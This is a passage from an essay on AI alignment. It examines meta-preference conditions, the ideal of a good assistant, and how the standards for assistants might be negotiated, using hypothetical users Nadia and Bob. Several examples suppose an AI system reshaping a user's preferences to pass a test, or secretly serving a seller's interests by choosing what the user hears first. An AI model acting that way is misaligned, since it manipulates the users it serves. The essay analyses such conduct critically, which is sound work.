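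Inner coherence is less reliable. In Kanwal and Tran's example, a person works longer hours to support a family, but the hours damage family life. They want the system to help revise the goal so that it serves the deeper commitment to the family. But some of the measures of conflict they suggest are symmetric, so a system could satisfy the condition equally well by weakening that commitment. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because a system can pass the test by changing the person so that they approve of the result.

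Nadia's two conversations are even harder to tell apart using these conditions. Neither conversation has to misinform her, leave her dissatisfied or put her in conflict with herself. The bounded influence condition can't be applied until someone chooses a baseline. The empowerment condition might support telling her about the effect of the order, which would be useful, but Kanwal and Tran leave its details open.

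Kanwal and Tran call the conditions "meta-preferences", but designers choose them, and a particular user might reject any of them. They acknowledge that their list reflects normative choices and is not uniquely correct. They also concede that comparing a person with how they would have developed without intervention works badly when their preferences already encode harm, as in addiction or violence. Someone then has to decide which preferences are harmful enough to justify intervening. The framework still requires such choices, but it makes them explicit, which should make them easier to criticise.

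### The duties of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* moves the choice further from the individual by arguing that a general-purpose assistant should conform to the ideal of a good assistant instead of matching its user's preferences. A good assistant admits that it is uncertain what the user values. When the user faces options that can't be ranked, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It puts her values ahead of her passing requests while leaving those values room to develop, and it won't harm other people on her behalf.

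According to the paper, developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on human ratings. The raters usually judge whether an answer meets standards for the job, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want that answer.

Standards for a role can settle a case that the user's preferences leave open. A patient may have no view about which of two treatments is better, but a doctor still shouldn't choose one for the commission. Similarly, even if we don't know what Nadia really thinks of chatbots that imitate the dead, we can criticise the assistant that told her about the widow to win a customer, because an adviser shouldn't secretly serve a seller.

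But the description of a good assistant says that a user's values should grow through "normatively acceptable" forms of exploration and reflection, which leaves open the original question of which forms are acceptable. The paper's answer is that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its standards. Where they haven't agreed, designers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Each group could run its own system if that system hardly affects anyone outside the group. For dangerous systems, the hope is that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

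Hypothetical agreement raises Carlsmith's questions again, because what people would agree to depends on how we imagine the negotiation. Separate systems would not help much in Nadia's case either, since an assistant with millions of users can affect public policy. A real negotiation is weaker if the participants get their information from the assistants they are regulating. But the public can criticise and revise a standard of conduct far more easily than a set of weights inside a model of one person. People also have long experience of arguing about what doctors, teachers and advisers owe to those who depend on them.

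### What meta-preferences can still rule out

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, criticise meta-preferences and similar corrections for relying on outside judgements, such as what counts as full information. They also object that these corrections can remove obviously distorted preferences but don't show what should replace them. They would instead ask whether a new value improves on an old one from the person's own point of view. The new value might correct an omission, or explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact could come to see both as part of respecting the person she is talking to. This test helps with some changes, but both of Nadia's possible views take account of the same considerations, so each might pass.

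Meta-preferences only rule options out, which is a serious weakness if they are meant to choose a person's values, but matters much less if they are meant to limit what an AI system may do to that person. A commenter on Armstrong's post mentions a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered their sober decisions while drunk and their drunken decisions while sober, and carried out only those they accepted in both states. This rule rejects some decisions without settling whether the drunk or the sober self is the true one.

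When every possible self could veto a system's policies, often only inaction was left, because Bob's possible selves want such different outcomes. They may agree more about the methods used to influence them. The original Bob and the converted Bob could both refuse to let a recommender lie to them or hide whose interests it serves. An assistant that openly helped Bob check his sources would do neither, although the converted Bob would dislike the result. Similarly, the Nadia who favours chatbots of the dead and the Nadia who opposes them could both object that a seller had picked their opinion for profit.

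This agreement isn't guaranteed. The converted Bob might forgive a lie he thinks led him to the truth, and some people may not mind a seller choosing what they hear first. Designers would have to ask people about a method before the system had influenced them, and forbid it only if they still objected when the question was reworded. Designers would also have to judge what counts as a lie or a hidden interest, but those judgements are narrower than deciding what Nadia should think.

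With the seller excluded, the assistant could still toss a coin to decide which story comes first, ask Nadia which she wants to hear first, or start where a conscientious teacher would and tell her that the order may affect her. Her objection to the seller rules out none of these, and they could lead her to opposite views. If she has no preference among them, her meta-preferences don't settle the choice, and whoever sets the standards for assistants has to make it.
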